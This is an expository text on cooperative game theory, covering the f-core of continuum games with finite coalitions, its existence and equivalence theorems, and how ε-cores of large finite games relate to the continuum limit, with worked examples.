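Suppose all players are alike and a group of n players earns n − 1. Wang (2020) uses this game in *Cooperation in Small Groups* to show that a stable outcome may not exist when groups can be arbitrarily large. Any stable outcome must treat these players equally, so if a group of n players forms, every player gets at most 1 − 1/n. But any n + 1 players could form a group and get 1 − 1/(n + 1) each, which is more, so no exactly feasible outcome is in the f-core.

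A payoff of 1 to everyone is nevertheless feasible as a limit, because a group of a million players can give each member a payoff only a millionth short of 1. No finite group can improve on a payoff of 1 to everyone, so it is in the f-core. We can think of the limit as describing groups that are very large but still a negligible share of the population.

### Existence with finitely many types

When side payments are possible and no group may have more than N members, linear programming proves that the f-core is nonempty. There are then only finitely many profiles. Assume that players may stay alone, and choose the weights w to maximise total output,

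Σ_f w(f)v(f), subject to Σ_f w(f)fᵢ = nᵢ for every i.

By duality, the maximum equals the smallest total payoff Σ nᵢxᵢ for which

Σᵢ fᵢxᵢ ≥ v(f) for every profile f.

Let w and x be solutions of these two problems. Then

Σ_f w(f)[Σᵢ fᵢxᵢ − v(f)] = Σᵢ nᵢxᵢ − Σ_f w(f)v(f) = 0.

No bracket is negative, so a group can form only if its members' payoffs add up to exactly what it earns. The payoffs are therefore exactly feasible, and no group can improve on them. This proof needs no balancedness condition, because the population can carry out any balanced schedule by forming the right numbers of groups.

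Wooders gives an example with cooks and helpers. One cook and two helpers can make a cake worth $10, and so can four cooks without helpers. A helper alone can make a cookie worth $1, and a cook alone makes nothing. The payoffs c and h must satisfy

c + 2h ≥ 10, 4c ≥ 10, h ≥ 1.

If there are more than two helpers per cook, some helpers have to make cookies, so competition keeps every helper's payoff at $1 and cooks get $8. If there are fewer than two helpers per cook, some cooks have to work in groups of four, so cooks get $2.50 and helpers get $3.75. At exactly two helpers per cook, the f-core contains both outcomes and everything between them.

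In a finite population, some players may be left without a team. If one of five cooks is left out, that cook will offer to replace another for less money, so the core is empty. In the continuum, the numbers of teams can always be adjusted so that everyone has a team.

The maximum output is a concave function of the type measures n₁, …, nₘ. Where this function is differentiable, a core payoff xᵢ is the marginal contribution of type i. A concave function is differentiable almost everywhere, so for almost all type distributions the f-core contains only one payoff list. The cooks and helpers have many core payoffs only when the ratio of cooks to helpers is exactly 1 to 2.

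Kaneko and Wooders's 1986 theorem also covers games without side payments and does not require a fixed bound on group size. It assumes that there are finitely many types and that groups with nearly the same proportions of types as the population cannot give all their members arbitrarily high payoffs. Some such bound on payoffs is necessary. For example, if a group of n identical players earns n², each member can get n. A large enough group can then do better than any finite payoffs its members have, so the f-core is empty. This game is a finite-group version of the club game, whose usual core is large.

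Wooders sketches the proof for games with side payments. The proof uses finite populations with the same proportions of types as the continuum. For any k, a large enough population has a payoff list xᵏ that no group can improve on by more than 1/k per member. The bound on payoffs per head keeps these lists bounded, so a subsequence converges to some list x. Any finite group fits into all sufficiently large populations, and its possible gain tends to 0, so it cannot improve on x.

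The assumption of finitely many types matters because it makes each xᵏ a list of m numbers, and every bounded sequence of such lists has a convergent subsequence. A bounded sequence of functions on a continuum may not have one. The argument also needs the limit in the definition of feasibility, since each xᵏ may require larger groups than the last. Wooders's survey states the theorem with exact feasibility, and the game with worth n − 1 is a counterexample to that version.

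### Infinitely many types

Kaneko and Wooders (1996), in *The Nonemptiness of the f-Core of a Game without Side Payments*, prove that the f-core is nonempty when all groups have at most a fixed number of members. The theorem covers assignment games, which match two sides of a market, and combinations of them, such as a market for houses together with a market for cars. According to Wooders's description of this work, the players' types can form any compact metric space, but whenever one member of a group can gain, it must be possible for all members to gain.

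Even with bounded groups, exact feasibility can fail when there are infinitely many types. Suppose women have numbers spread evenly over [0, 1]. There are equally many men, whose numbers are also spread evenly over [0, 1], and in every range of numbers half the men live in the east and half in the west. Each number belongs to one woman, one eastern man and one western man. A couple with numbers s and t earns 2 − (s − t)², and single players earn 0.

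Average output per couple can equal 2 only if almost everybody marries someone with the same number. This is impossible, because the women with eastern husbands would have to make up exactly half of every interval, and no set can do that. But we can cut [0, 1] into short intervals and let the women in the left half of each interval marry its eastern men and the other women its western men. The partners' numbers are then almost equal, so paying everybody 1 is feasible as a limit. This outcome is in the f-core, because no couple can earn more than 2. An exactly feasible outcome pays less than 2 per couple on average, so some man and woman with almost equal numbers could do better together.

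Wang proves existence without the limit for any compact space of types, when side payments are possible, group sizes are bounded and a group's worth depends continuously on its members' types. The payoff can also be chosen as a continuous function of type, so similar players get similar payoffs. This does not contradict the example, because Wang describes an assignment by the measure of each kind of group, without specifying who belongs to which group. Half of the women with number t can then marry eastern men and half western men, which makes sense only if there are many women with each number. So for bounded groups, the limit is unnecessary with finitely many types, while with infinitely many types, whether it is needed depends on whether we want an actual partition of the players.

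Wang's proof uses optimal transport, the theory of moving one distribution of mass onto another as efficiently as possible. If everyone belongs to a pair, we can describe an assignment as a symmetric transport plan that sends each player's type to her partner's. For groups of up to N members, Wang uses plans with N! coordinates, where each coordinate has the population's distribution of types. When groups have two or three members, for example, a pair [i, j] becomes the list [i, i, i, j, j, j] and a trio [i, j, k] becomes [i, i, j, j, k, k]. If two groups give the same list, the proof keeps the higher output per member. A duality theorem for transport problems then gives the payoffs, as linear programming does for finitely many types.

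This also helps with computation. With 1,000 types and groups of up to four, the linear programme has about 4.2 × 10¹⁰ unknowns, one for each profile. By a result of Gero Friesecke and Daniela Vögler, the transport version needs only 25,000 unknowns, but the reduced problem is combinatorial and no longer a linear programme.

### Payoffs that players cannot lower

Comprehensiveness lets a group secure any payoffs below those it can produce. This assumption is unnatural in some matching problems and in hedonic games, where players care only about who is in their group. If a group gives its two members utilities 2 and 1, there may be no way to reduce the first member's utility to 1 while leaving the second's unchanged.

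Konishi and Simeonov prove that, even without comprehensiveness, the f-core is nonempty when there are finitely many types and group sizes are bounded. They apply Kakutani's fixed point theorem directly to the continuum game. Without comprehensiveness, players of the same type may get different payoffs. For example, suppose all players are alike, a player alone gets 0, and every pair consists of a leader who gets 2 and a follower who gets 1. In the f-core, half the population leads and half follows. Two followers cannot both gain by forming a new pair, because one of them would still be a follower. All players could get the same payoff only by staying alone, but then any two would gain by forming a pair. With comprehensiveness, the leaders could waste one unit each, and equal payoffs of 1 would also be in the f-core.

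Konishi and Simeonov also note that their theorem implies Scarf's. The argument starts with a finite balanced game with comprehensive sets V(S) and replaces each player i by a continuum of players of type i with total measure 1. Only groups with at most one member of each type can form. By the theorem, this new game has an f-core outcome. Let xᵢ be the lowest payoff among players of type i, ignoring null sets. Because the sets V(S) are comprehensive, every kind of group S that forms can secure x for its members. The measures w_S of these groups satisfy Σ_{S∋i} w_S = 1 for every i, so they are balancing weights, and balancedness implies that the original grand coalition can secure x. If a coalition could improve on x, the players with the lowest payoffs in the corresponding types could have blocked the f-core outcome. So x is in the core of the finite game.

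### Axioms for the core

The same axioms can describe the core of a finite game and the f-core, because coalitions are finite in both models. Wooders mentions one such axiomatisation, which she and Eyal Winter developed. It builds on Bezalel Peleg's work on finite games and uses two properties that relate a game to smaller games.

Given an outcome x and a finite set S of players, any group within S may, in the reduced game on S, recruit players outside S, provided it gives those outsiders what they get under x. A solution has the *reduced game property* if, whenever x is in the solution of the whole game, its restriction to S is in the solution of the reduced game on S. It has the *converse reduced game property* if x is in the solution of the whole game whenever its restriction to each pair of players is in the solution of the reduced game on that pair.

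This behavior of the f-core is easy to explain when side payments are allowed. If some members R of S could gain by recruiting outsiders Q, then R and Q together would earn more than they get under x, so they could share the excess and block x. Conversely, suppose a finite group C can block x. Choose a member i of C and a player j outside C, who must exist because C is finite and there is a continuum of players. In the reduced game on {i, j}, player i can recruit the rest of C, pay them what they get under x, and keep the excess, so x fails the test for this pair.

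These properties would not hold in the same way if only coalitions of positive measure could form, because a pair of players would then have no power in either game.

### Comparison with coalitions of positive measure

For the games with side payments, finitely many types and bounded groups, the two kinds of core agree. Let Π(n₁, …, nₘ) be the maximum output of a population with these type measures. A coalition S of positive measure can split into finite groups and earn Π(μ₁(S), …, μₘ(S)), where μᵢ(S) is the measure of its members of type i. Π is concave, and doubling all the measures doubles it, so by the earlier result on production games, each core outcome gives a fixed amount pᵢ per unit of type i. These amounts are exactly the payoffs x in the linear programme. For example, the game with girls and boys is the glove market min(μ₁, μ₂) with a surplus on one side.

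The usual core and the f-core can differ when large coalitions can do more than finite groups. In the quota game, a coalition must contain at least a fraction q of the population to earn anything. For q < 1, the game's usual core is empty. If only finite groups can form, nobody earns anything, and the f-core gives everyone 0.

Wang also studies groups whose sizes lie between two positive fractions of the population. It may be impossible to divide the population into the best such groups, so Wang divides many copies of it instead. In the quota game, the players in these copies can form groups of size exactly q with nobody left out. Each group earns 1, so a payoff of 1/q per unit of population is stable. This is the same payoff that became possible earlier when we raised v(T) to 1/q.

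In an exchange economy without externalities, the f-core, Aumann's core and the set of competitive allocations coincide under standard assumptions. Hammond's proof replaces the large coalitions in Aumann's argument with finite groups. As before, it uses the rational net trades that a positive measure of traders would prefer. Suppose zero is a weighted average of some of these trades, tⱼ. Because the trades have rational coordinates, the weights can be rational too, and multiplying them by a common denominator gives whole numbers kⱼ with Σ kⱼtⱼ = 0. A finite group with kⱼ traders who prefer tⱼ, for each j, can carry out these trades and block the allocation.

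For example, suppose many traders would like to give up two apples for one pear, and many others would like to give up two pears for four apples. Two traders of the first kind and one of the second can trade among themselves. If no such group exists, a separating hyperplane gives the prices, as in Aumann's proof. The argument doesn't need Lyapunov's theorem.

### Widespread externalities

An externality is widespread if it depends on what the whole population does, so that no finite group can change it. Pollution and traffic are typical examples. Hammond, Kaneko and Wooders proved in 1989 that the f-core still coincides with the competitive outcomes when trading causes such externalities. In these outcomes, each trader takes prices and the externalities as given.

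Aumann's core need not have this property. Suppose there is no trade, and each person gains 1 from burning coal but loses twice the fraction of the population that burns it. Since nobody can change this fraction alone, everyone gains by burning coal. In the only f-core outcome, everyone burns it and gets 1 − 2 = −1. The whole population could block this outcome by agreeing not to burn coal, which would give everyone 0. Any coalition with more than half the population could also gain by stopping, even if all outsiders continued, because each member of a coalition containing a fraction s of the population would get −2(1 − s) > −1.

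Which core is more appropriate depends on whether a large part of the population can make and keep an agreement. Wooders argues that there may be no mechanism to coordinate everybody, so that only small groups form even though large ones could gain. The f-core then describes what happens, but the outcome is not guaranteed to be efficient.

Hammond extended the equivalence result to externalities that do not come from trade. He also allows traders to have their own production possibilities and does not assume they can throw goods away. He shows that every f-core allocation has prices at which almost every trader's net trade costs zero and no preferred trade costs less than zero. A full competitive equilibrium requires preferred trades to cost more than zero. This follows if, for example, preferences are continuous, each trader's feasible trades form a closed convex set, and almost every trader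 could also choose a trade with negative cost.

In *Competing Teams in Large Markets*, Konishi and Simeonov model firms as finite production teams formed by atomless players of finitely many types. Changes in market conditions or pollution can affect everyone's payoffs, and these widespread externalities may lead to a variety of equilibrium outcomes.

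## What continuum results say about large finite games

Real populations are finite, so a nonempty core in the continuum matters mainly if large finite games have something similar. In one game with n identical players, any two can earn 1 together, a single player earns 0, and a larger group earns 1 for each pair it can form. If n is odd and at least 3, the players can form only (n − 1)/2 pairs. Each player then gets (n − 1)/(2n) on average, so two players together average (n − 1)/n. Some pair therefore gets less than the 1 it could earn on its own, and the core is empty however large n is.

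The f-core of the continuum version contains the payoff that gives each player 1/2, but every second finite game it is supposed to approximate has an empty core.

The finite games do come close to having a nonempty core. If all players get (n − 1)/(2n), each pair gets 1/n less than it could earn on its own, or 1/(2n) less per member. The shortfall per member is 1/6 with three players and 1/202 with 101. If breaking away costs each member at least that much, nobody gains by it.

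### The ε-core

With side payments, the ε-core of a finite game consists of the payoff lists x with

Σ_{i∈N} xᵢ ≤ v(N) and Σ_{i∈S} xᵢ ≥ v(S) − ε|S| for every coalition S,

where |S| is the number of members of S. As in the continuum, a coalition blocks only if all its members can gain more than ε.

A version of the Bondareva–Shapley test applies to ε-cores. Let b be the largest value of Σ w_S v(S) over all balancing weights. Kovalenkov and Wooders (1999), in *An explicit bound on ε for nonemptiness of ε-cores of games*, note that the ε-core is nonempty exactly when b ≤ v(N) + εn. For odd n, the pair game has v(N) = (n − 1)/2 and b = n/2, which is attained by giving every pair weight 1/(n − 1). The difference b − v(N) is always 1/2, so the smallest possible ε is 1/(2n), which shrinks as the population grows.

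### Replicating a game

Wooders opens her 1983 paper on replica games with the same example in other units: production takes two people, and a third only gets in the way. In her general model there are T types, and the rth game has r players of each type. Players of the same type are interchangeable, and what a coalition can secure does not shrink as r grows. She assumes that

- the games are superadditive,
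- some constant bounds every payoff that the whole population can achieve while paying players of the same type equally, and
- the set V(N) of each game is convex.

Then for every ε > 0 the ε-core is nonempty once r is large enough. If the sets V(S) are also comprehensive, a single list of T payoffs, one for each type, works for all large r. Unlike Weber's 1979 paper on ε-cores, the theorem does not assume balancedness.

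Replication makes balancedness unnecessary. With two copies of every player, the three half-time pairs of the three-player game become three full-time pairs. In general, the balancing weights that matter are rational, so some number m of copies of each player turns any balanced schedule into a partition.

If r is not a multiple of m, a few players of each type remain without a group. By convexity, the population can average over all the ways of choosing who stays out. In the pair game, each player then gets 1/2 in a fraction (n − 1)/n of the cases, so the average payoff is again (n − 1)/(2n). As r grows, the left-over players become a negligible share of the population, so the population can achieve almost everything that part-time schedules would allow. By Scarf's theorem, the game in which those schedules are feasible has a core outcome.

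Convexity is a real restriction. Kovalenkov and Wooders suggest a variant of the pair game in which partners can split their earnings as they like but cannot transfer anything to other pairs. If n is odd, some player is alone and gets 0, and some player in a pair gets at most 1/2. These two could form a pair and gain 1/4 each. So the ε-core is empty for every ε < 1/4, however large the odd n, although 1/2 for everyone is still in the f-core of the continuum version.

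Shubik and Wooders (1983), in *Approximate Cores of Replica Games and Economies*, assume only superadditivity and a bound on payoffs per head. Wooders explains that the payoffs in their approximate core only have to be right for most players. In the variant, paying 1/2 to all players but one is enough. This is closer to how the continuum model ignores a null set.

### When small groups are enough

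With side payments, per-capita boundedness means that v(S) ≤ C|S| for some constant C and all groups S. Together with superadditivity, this is enough if the proportions of the types stay fixed. If they can vary, we need a stronger condition, small-group effectiveness, which means that for every ε > 0 there is a size B such that any group can split into subgroups of at most B members and lose at most ε per member.

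In the pair game, B = 2 works without loss. In the earlier game where n players earn n − 1, splitting into subgroups of size B loses at most 1/B per member. Small groups are therefore effective there too, although no fixed size captures all the gains.

*Approximate Cores of Large Games* (Wooders and Zame, 1984) went beyond replica games but assumed a bound on what one player can add to a coalition. *Inessentiality of Large Groups and the Approximate Core Property* (Wooders, 1992) proved that, under a mild boundedness condition, all sufficiently large games have nonempty ε-cores if and only if small groups are effective. *Small group effectiveness, per capita boundedness and nonemptiness of approximate cores* (Wooders, 2008) extended the nonemptiness result to games without side payments.

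Wooders (2010), *Cores of many-player games; nonemptiness and equal treatment*, makes the clearest connection with the continuum. She shows that small-group effectiveness is equivalent to a condition she calls small-group negligibility. The condition is that if output per head converges as a population grows, it still converges to the same limit when further players are added whose share of the population tends to zero. This condition is built into a continuum model, where null sets of players have no effect. Wooders argues that it is therefore necessary if a continuum is to approximate a large finite population.

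Small-group effectiveness implies per-capita boundedness. The converse holds if there are finitely many types and each type that is present makes up at least some fixed fraction of the population.

### How large is large enough

A limit theorem does not tell us whether a hundred players are many. Kovalenkov and Wooders give a bound that applies to a single game. Suppose that

- the players fall into T types, and treating players of the same type as identical changes worths by at most δ per head,
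- no group earns more than C per head, and
- restricting groups to B members costs at most β per head.

If the game is superadditive and has side payments, its ε-core is nonempty whenever

ε ≥ K(T, B)·C/n + δ + β.

K(T, B) is the sum of the sizes of all groups with at most B members, counting each possible composition once. With one type and B = 2, the groups have one or two members, so K = 1 + 2 = 3. In the pair game C = 1/2, so the bound is 3/(2n). This is three times what is needed, but both shrink in proportion to 1/n.

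The proof starts from the best balanced schedule and rounds down the number of groups of each composition to a whole number. This loses less than one group of each composition. Together, the lost groups could have earned at most K(T, B)·C, so the average loss per player is at most K(T, B)·C/n.

K grows quickly with T and B. For the cooks and helpers of the previous section, T = 2, B = 4 and K = 40. The best team earns 10/3 dollars per head, so the bound is about 133/n dollars, or 13 cents with a thousand players. If all players are slightly different, we can choose how finely to sort them into types. Finer types reduce δ but increase K, so they are worthwhile only in larger populations.

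Without side payments, the theorem requires V(N) to be convex and some transfers to be possible. If a player who gives up one unit can always raise another's payoff by at least q, the first and last terms of the bound are divided by q, so the bound becomes useless as q approaches 0.

### Finding the limit directly

Wooders's 1983 proof approximates each finite game by a balanced one. Allouch and Wooders (2017), in *On the nonemptiness of approximate cores of large games*, work directly with the limit. They assume superadditivity, interchangeable players within each type, convex payoff sets and small-group effectiveness. The 1983 theorem required the proportions of the types to be the same in every game, whereas the 2017 paper lets them vary as long as they converge to positive limits.

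Their proof uses the set Γ of all payoff lists, with one payoff per type, that some mix of types can achieve up to an arbitrarily small loss. Take the game of girls and boys in which a couple earns 1 and a single player earns 0. A list (g, b) is in Γ if g + b ≤ 1, since equal numbers of girls and boys can achieve it. It is also in Γ if g ≤ 0 or b ≤ 0, because girls alone can achieve g ≤ 0 whatever b is, and boys alone can achieve b ≤ 0 whatever g is.

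No group can object to a list on the boundary of Γ. If a group could give all its members a fixed amount more than the list does, its own mix of types could achieve every list slightly above it, and the original list would lie in the interior of Γ. We still need to find a boundary list that the actual mix of types can achieve. If there are twice as many boys as girls, the only such list is (1, 0). Couples and single boys can together achieve it whenever there are at least as many boys as girls, whereas (1/2, 1/2) requires equal numbers. The list (1, 0) is also the f-core outcome we found before.

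With more types or without side payments, we cannot find the answer directly. Allouch and Wooders assign to each list in Γ the set of mixes that can achieve it, and add limits to close this correspondence. Each set of mixes is convex, because two populations that can each achieve a list can also achieve it together. A fixed point theorem then produces a boundary list v* for the limiting mix. For every ε > 0, subtracting ε from each type's payoff in v* gives a list in the ε-core of all sufficiently large games in the sequence.

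### Equal treatment

In the pair game with two players, the core contains every division of 1. With four players, it contains only the division that gives each player 1/2. Any pair must get at least 1, and so must the other two players. Since the total is only 2, every pair gets exactly 1, which is possible only if all four payoffs are equal.

Wooders proved a general version in 1983. Suppose that groups of bounded size can realise all the gains from cooperation, that players can transfer at least some utility, and that there are more players of each type than any such group needs. Then every core outcome gives players of the same type equal payoffs. If player i got less than player j of the same type, a group containing j but not i could replace j with i and share the difference.

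In the ε-core this holds only approximately. Wooders (2010) shows that if small groups are effective, ε is small and the population is large, most players of each abundant type get nearly the average payoff of their type. In the pair game, for example, every payoff in the ε-core gives any two players at least 1 − 2ε together, while the average payoff is at most 1/2. With ε = 0.001, so fewer than 2% of the players can get more than 0.55.

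The Shapley value treats identical players alike in any finite game. Wooders and Zame (1987) show in *Large Games* that the value lies in the ε-core for a broad class of large games with side payments. This result is consistent with what we know about the asymptotic value.

### Where the limit misleads

Having many players does not ensure a nonempty ε-core if only large coalitions are productive. In an example from Wooders's 1994 survey, a coalition with a share x of the k players earns 0 if x ≤ 1/3, k(3x − 1) if x is between 1/3 and 2/3, and k if x ≥ 2/3. Equal division gives everyone 1, but any two thirds of the players could earn 3/2 each on their own. If k is a multiple of 3, the ε-core is therefore empty for every ε < 1/2. The core of the continuum version is also empty, so in this example it agrees with the large finite games.

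Continuum results fail to carry over to large finite games when a type is indispensable but scarce. The survey describes a game by Wooders and Zame that has k players of each of three scarce types and 2k² ordinary players. A group with j players from each of two scarce types and j² ordinary players earns j², for any j up to k. No group earns more than 1 per head.

This is the three-player game from the first section on a larger scale. Any two of the three scarce types can earn k², but all three together can earn no more. Giving each of the three large groups weight 1/2 yields 3k²/2, so ε must be at least

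(k²/2)/(2k² + 3k) = k/(4k + 6).

This increases from 1/10 at k = 1 towards 1/4, so approximate cores get harder to find as the population grows. In the continuum limit, the scarce types form a null set and the ordinary players can earn nothing among themselves. Everyone therefore gets 0 in the f-core, even though output per head in the finite games approaches 1/2.

When some players are scarce, the core can also contain outcomes that pay identical abundant players differently. In an example from Wooders's 2010 paper, a coalition earns 1 per member if it contains the one special player and at least one ordinary player, and nothing otherwise. With m ordinary players, the core contains an outcome that pays them 1/m, 2/m and so on up to 1, and gives the rest to the special player. The ordinary players' payoffs remain spread between 0 and 1 however large m is.

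Even when small groups are effective, the continuum core can exclude outcomes that are in the ε-core of a large finite game. For fixed proportions of types, the ε-core outcomes that treat each type equally approach the continuum core as the population grows and ε shrinks. Wooders's survey states that this happens uniformly for all large games in which every type has at least a fixed share, but glove markets are counterexamples. Suppose a pair of gloves is worth 1, a million people own one left glove each, and a million and one people own one right glove each. The core gives everything to the owners of left gloves, as it does in a continuum with any surplus of right gloves. But if the left owners get 1/2 each and the right owners share the rest equally, a left owner and a right owner together get only about half a millionth less than their pair is worth. An ε of a quarter of a millionth is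 enough to put this division in the ε-core. The continuum core is therefore a reliable guide to such a market only if the surplus is large compared with the cost of forming a coalition.
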